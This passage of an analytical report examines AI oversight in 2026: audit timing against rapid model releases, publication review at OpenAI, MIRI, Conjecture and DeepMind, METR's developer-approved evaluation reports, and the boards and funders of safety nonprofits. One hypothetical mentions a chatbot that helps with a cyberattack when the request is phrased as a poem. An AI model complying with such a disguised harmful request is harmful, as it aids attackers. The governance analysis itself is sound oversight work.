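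The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes internal controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the one-page document. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Reuters notes that the accord does not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews. A company could hire a friendly consultant for a week, rename an existing committee and claim to have complied. The accord's main value may be that Meta and SpaceX, whose founders control the votes, have publicly accepted that an outsider should review their work.

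### By the calendar or by capability?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. At that pace an annual audit would span about six releases:

365 / 60 ≈ 6.1

If a company released a model every 60 days, starting on day 60, an auditor who arrived on day 365 would find that five of the six models already had successors. The first would have been available for 305 days, and the six would have been available for an average of 155 days. One interval is a small sample, but Anthropic also released four successors to Opus 4.6 between early February and late September, or about one every eight weeks.

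An auditor reviewing a full year of Anthropic's safety decisions would have to determine which version of its safety policy applied to each one, because the company adopted five versions between February and July 2026.

Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as whether staff can report problems safely, whether directors receive bad news and whether the people named in the policy do the work it assigns them. Another advantage is that a company cannot postpone them by deciding that nothing important has happened.

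A review triggered by a dangerous capability is better timed than a scheduled one, but somebody has to recognise the capability first. Anthropic uses both kinds. Besides its regular reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, the deadline is a short 30 days, but it runs only from when Anthropic itself determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

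This leaves room for both honest delay and evasion. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Self-reports are poor evidence of the exact figure, but a doubling is surely reason enough to ask whether the last risk report still holds. A review schedule based on public releases would have missed these models because customers had not seen any of them.

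A company could instead choose triggers that are less open to interpretation. The European code suggests lighter tests at set points during development, which a developer can define by time, computing power used or the number of people with access. If Anthropic's embedded evaluators had to conduct a review at the end of every large training run, they would have done three in about four months for those three models. Each review would have to be much shorter than METR's 11-week study. The evaluators could start with what had changed since the last model, and tell the board and the trust directly if they needed more time.

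## Who decides what research is pursued and published

Outside evaluators and a company's own researchers can warn the public about a system only if somebody lets them publish. Many AI organisations control this through publication review, in which an author submits a draft, reviewers look for reasons to hold it back, and a manager releases, delays or withholds it. Managers also decide what people study, which is an earlier and less visible form of control.

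### Hazard, competition and embarrassment

Reviewers may object to a paper because it would help someone do harm, because it would help a competitor, or because it would make the organisation look bad. All three objections can apply to one paper. Suppose a researcher discovers that a company's chatbot will help with a cyberattack if the user writes the request as a poem. The poem would help criminals, an explanation of why it works might show competitors how the company trains its models, and news coverage would put off customers.

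If the same manager applies all three grounds, hazard is the easiest to cite, because disputing it can look like arguing for helping criminals. The author may never learn which ground decided the matter. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Both reasons may have been sincere, but readers could not tell whether either would have been enough alone.

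Different reasons for withholding research call for different decisions. A hazard often lies in a few details, so the author can remove them and publish the finding. The hazard may also be temporary. Computer security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker, allow a fixed time for repairs, often 90 days, and then publish. A commercial delay can end when competitors have caught up. A delay to avoid embarrassment has no obvious end date, and the embarrassment usually comes from the paper's conclusion. A reviewer who wants to cut the conclusion but doesn't object to the method is probably not worried about misuse.

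### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

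Releasing a model in stages makes sense when its dangers are uncertain, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have copied. OpenAI also gave its reason publicly, so others could dispute it. Many researchers did, and some thought the secrecy was mainly good publicity. The lack of misuse did not settle the argument, because the model may have been harmless or the precaution may have worked.

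OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models on its own servers and sells access to them. This lets it monitor how people use a model and withdraw it if necessary, but it also protects the company's revenue. Because caution and commercial interest now often lead to the same choice, it is harder to tell which was the reason for it.

### MIRI keeps its results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, set out a policy in its *2018 Update* (2018) of keeping most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Most scientists, by contrast, publish their results unless they have a reason not to. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to the problem of discussing dangerous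 work.

MIRI wanted to understand how to reliably aim a very capable AI at a chosen goal, but could not predict what else that understanding might make possible. Nate Soares, then its executive director, compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of a computer's rounding errors without making it any faster, so publishing it does no harm. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up dangerous AI.

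MIRI also had reasons for secrecy that were less about hazard. Writing for outsiders took time, and MIRI doubted that half-finished ideas would help them much. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where sharing an idea later required everyone's support. MIRI accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, get criticism and raise money.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the private research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Secrecy kept out people who might have diagnosed the failure, though it may not have caused it.

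Thomas Kwa, who worked on a later project with Soares, thinks its members should have shared more. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a 2023 discussion, he explains that they feared spreading a way of thinking that could eventually help OpenAI build more capable models. He estimated the risk by multiplying two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the way of thinking is useful) × P(it spreads, if it is useful)

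Kwa put the chance that the team's research was useful at 15%. He put the chance that it would spread at 15% if the team was careful, or 50% if its members talked to many people without publishing. The risk that it was useful and would spread was therefore between about 2% and 7.5%. Earlier he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples the risk to between about 7% and 22.5%. He calls all these numbers very rough, but they show how much the case for secrecy depended on the team's opinion of its own ideas.

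Soares replied that he had only thought it possible that his ideas would speed up AI. He had also left decisions about sharing to a colleague, though he conceded that the rest of the team might not have understood this. Researchers may therefore have kept more work secret than the person they were deferring to had asked.

By January 2024 MIRI expected to prioritise policy and public communication over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it needed to argue for this publicly. It is unclear whether its 2018 policy of not publishing research by default still formally applies, but the policy matters less now that MIRI mainly tries to persuade the public.

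### Conjecture tries to isolate the hazard

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI company in London, covers information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI. It expressly excludes threats to the company's public relations or reputation. The policy classes each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while staff may discuss a private one with certain groups.

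Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture, coordinates its disclosure policy and knows every secret. If a researcher asks to start a project in secret, Leahy normally has to agree, and he must justify a refusal. Making a private project public is much harder, because every member must consent and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and suggested people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

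Leahy cannot publish a project over his staff's objections, which is an unusual limit on a founder. But one nervous team member can block publication indefinitely. Leahy also decides whether a leak of a secret was deliberate, and anyone who leaks deliberately is dismissed immediately. If he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides.

Conjecture defends its strictness by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each of n people independently keeps it with probability p, all of them keep it with probability pⁿ. With 30 people, that is 74% if each is 99% reliable, but 21% if each is 95% reliable.

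Conjecture's policy gives more detail on who decides than on how they should decide. It lists five examples of hazardous information, such as code that trains AI systems faster, and leaves other cases to judgement. Even a rule about hazards cannot completely exclude commercial motives, because a competitor would also want code that speeds up training. Conjecture planned to review the policy with its staff every quarter, but outsiders cannot easily tell how its practice has changed since 2022.

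### Google DeepMind delays papers to protect its products

At Google DeepMind, the reported reasons for tighter rules were mainly commercial and reputational. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory was vetting papers more strictly, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and authors often had to convince several staff members that their work was worth publishing. A researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the laboratory releasing the Transformer papers now.

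According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind would not release some papers, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than competitors' models. DeepMind replied that its updated rules preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research. That may be true of most of their work, but a large laboratory can publish hundreds of papers while withholding the few that would hurt it most.

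A company can reasonably keep an invention to itself for six months, and slowing the spread of new capabilities may make AI safer. Suppressing an unflattering comparison is much harder to defend, because only Google benefits while customers and regulators lose information about which model is better.

Developers have also held back safety results. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (August 2025) describes a letter criticising Google for delaying its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and asking it to publish such reports on a set timetable. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. California's SB 53 has since reduced developers' discretion by requiring reports.

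### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

A study that predicts job losses contains nothing criminals could use, so if OpenAI withheld one, it would have to do so for commercial or reputational reasons, or because it doubted the study's quality.

WIRED reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Its four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, complained in an internal message that the team was in effect acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*.

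OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that he did not want to avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Staff could read this as a request to look for solutions to the problems they found, or as a hint that a paper with only bad news was unwelcome.

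Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, so the economists worked under an executive responsible for OpenAI's relations with governments and the public. The team found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may be accurate, but outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI treats good and bad findings equally unless they know which studies it began. Medical journals faced a similar problem and began requiring researchers to register clinical trials in advance. OpenAI could publicly list each economic study when it starts, without promising what it will say about the results.

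### When a company approves its evaluator's report

Cunningham now works at METR, which has sometimes needed OpenAI's permission to publish too. METR (2026) opened its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR had accepted the same condition for its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Lawyers may look for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's image, and that is a poor reason to change an evaluator's findings.

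The cuts can be modest. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He wrote that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to take his word for that, but with the list they can at least ask about specific omissions.

METR can avoid needing a developer's approval by testing a model after its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations, done without any company's involvement, of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But METR then lacks the private information that developers can provide, such as the unedited reasoning OpenAI let it read from GPT-5.6 Sol. The terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, which let the company redact METR's findings but not veto them,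 are a better compromise.

### Research that never starts

Freedom to publish does not help a researcher whose project has ended. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and that the team's economic researchers moved under Chatterji. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google had broken up the DeepMind team behind AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system that predicts protein shapes, while overhauling its research strategy.

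Every organisation has to stop some projects to pay for others, so stopping one and funding another does not prove that managers wanted to avoid unwelcome results. But when managers stop a project early, there is no draft to dispute, so outsiders are less likely to notice than if a reviewer had blocked a finished paper.

MIRI was more open about changing direction than about its results. When its leaders gave up on their main research in 2020, they announced it and discussed what might have gone wrong. In 2024 MIRI let a colleague argue in a footnote to its new strategy that it should keep a substantial focus on research. Publishing a dissent like this is easy and shows donors and directors that informed people disagree.

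### Founders and boards at small nonprofits

At a nonprofit laboratory, the directors can usually overrule the founder who chooses the research, or appoint someone else to run the laboratory. Whether they would depends on who they are. American charities must disclose some of this in Form 990, a public tax return that lists the directors and the number who are independent. They must also state whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy.

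The form's test of independence is mostly about money. A director generally counts as independent if the charity did not employ them or pay them more than $10,000 for other work, and if they and their family had no reportable business dealings with it. A founder's close friend can therefore qualify. The form also does not require a charity to disclose who can block a paper.

MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky, no longer manages it day to day, but he retains power as chair of the board, a role he took on in 2023. The board oversees the chief executive, Malo Bourgon. In 2018 another director, Anna Salamon, was also president of a nonprofit that ran recruiting workshops with MIRI. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field and give directors relevant knowledge, but they can also make it awkward to oppose a colleague's favourite project.

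METR began as a project that Beth Barnes ran at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. METR's *Beth Barnes* describes her as founder and chief executive but does not specify whether she sits on the board. Emma Abele, a former METR executive director who helped turn the project into a separate nonprofit, is a board member and has been on leave from the staff since February 2025, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. Abele is well placed to notice problems, but she is not a detached judge because she helped make many of the decisions that shaped the organisation.

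In its published conflict-of-interest policy for assessing companies, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in the relevant report. This protects readers from hidden conflicts with those companies, but it does not establish whether METR's directors could overrule Barnes.

Readers can use Form 990 to check whether founders sit on the boards of ARC, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, a safety laboratory that Adam Gleave co-founded. They can also compare the number of independent directors with the size of each board. Two independent directors on a five-member board, for example, cannot outvote the other three, even if the charity has an excellent conflict-of-interest policy.

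### Funders as a check and a dependency

Funders sometimes get a direct say. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Most donors can only ask questions and threaten to stop giving, and they need to see the research to do that well.

Secrecy weakened this check at MIRI. The institute knew in 2018 that donors would find it harder to judge work they could not read, but thought money had become less of a constraint. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's share was:

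4.38 / (4.38 + 0.903 + 1.1) ≈ 69%

A funder that provides much of a charity's income can insist on a private briefing, but a small donor probably cannot. The funder could also force the charity to abandon a line of research by losing interest in it, whatever the directors thought of the work.

Reserves reduce that dependence. At the end of 2024 MIRI wrote that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021. A charity with several years of reserves can pursue an unpopular idea that turns out to be right, but it can also persist with a bad one for longer before it has to persuade anyone to fund it.

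METR spreads its funding risk across foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It bans money from developers and donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its published summary of these rules does not mention donors who own shares in a developer, and anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic. The European contract could also become awkward, because METR is helping the office develop methods that METR may later need to criticise.

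METR now gets free computing from the developers it assesses. Donors could pay for that computing instead, but METR would still need permission from developers to study their unreleased models and internal records.
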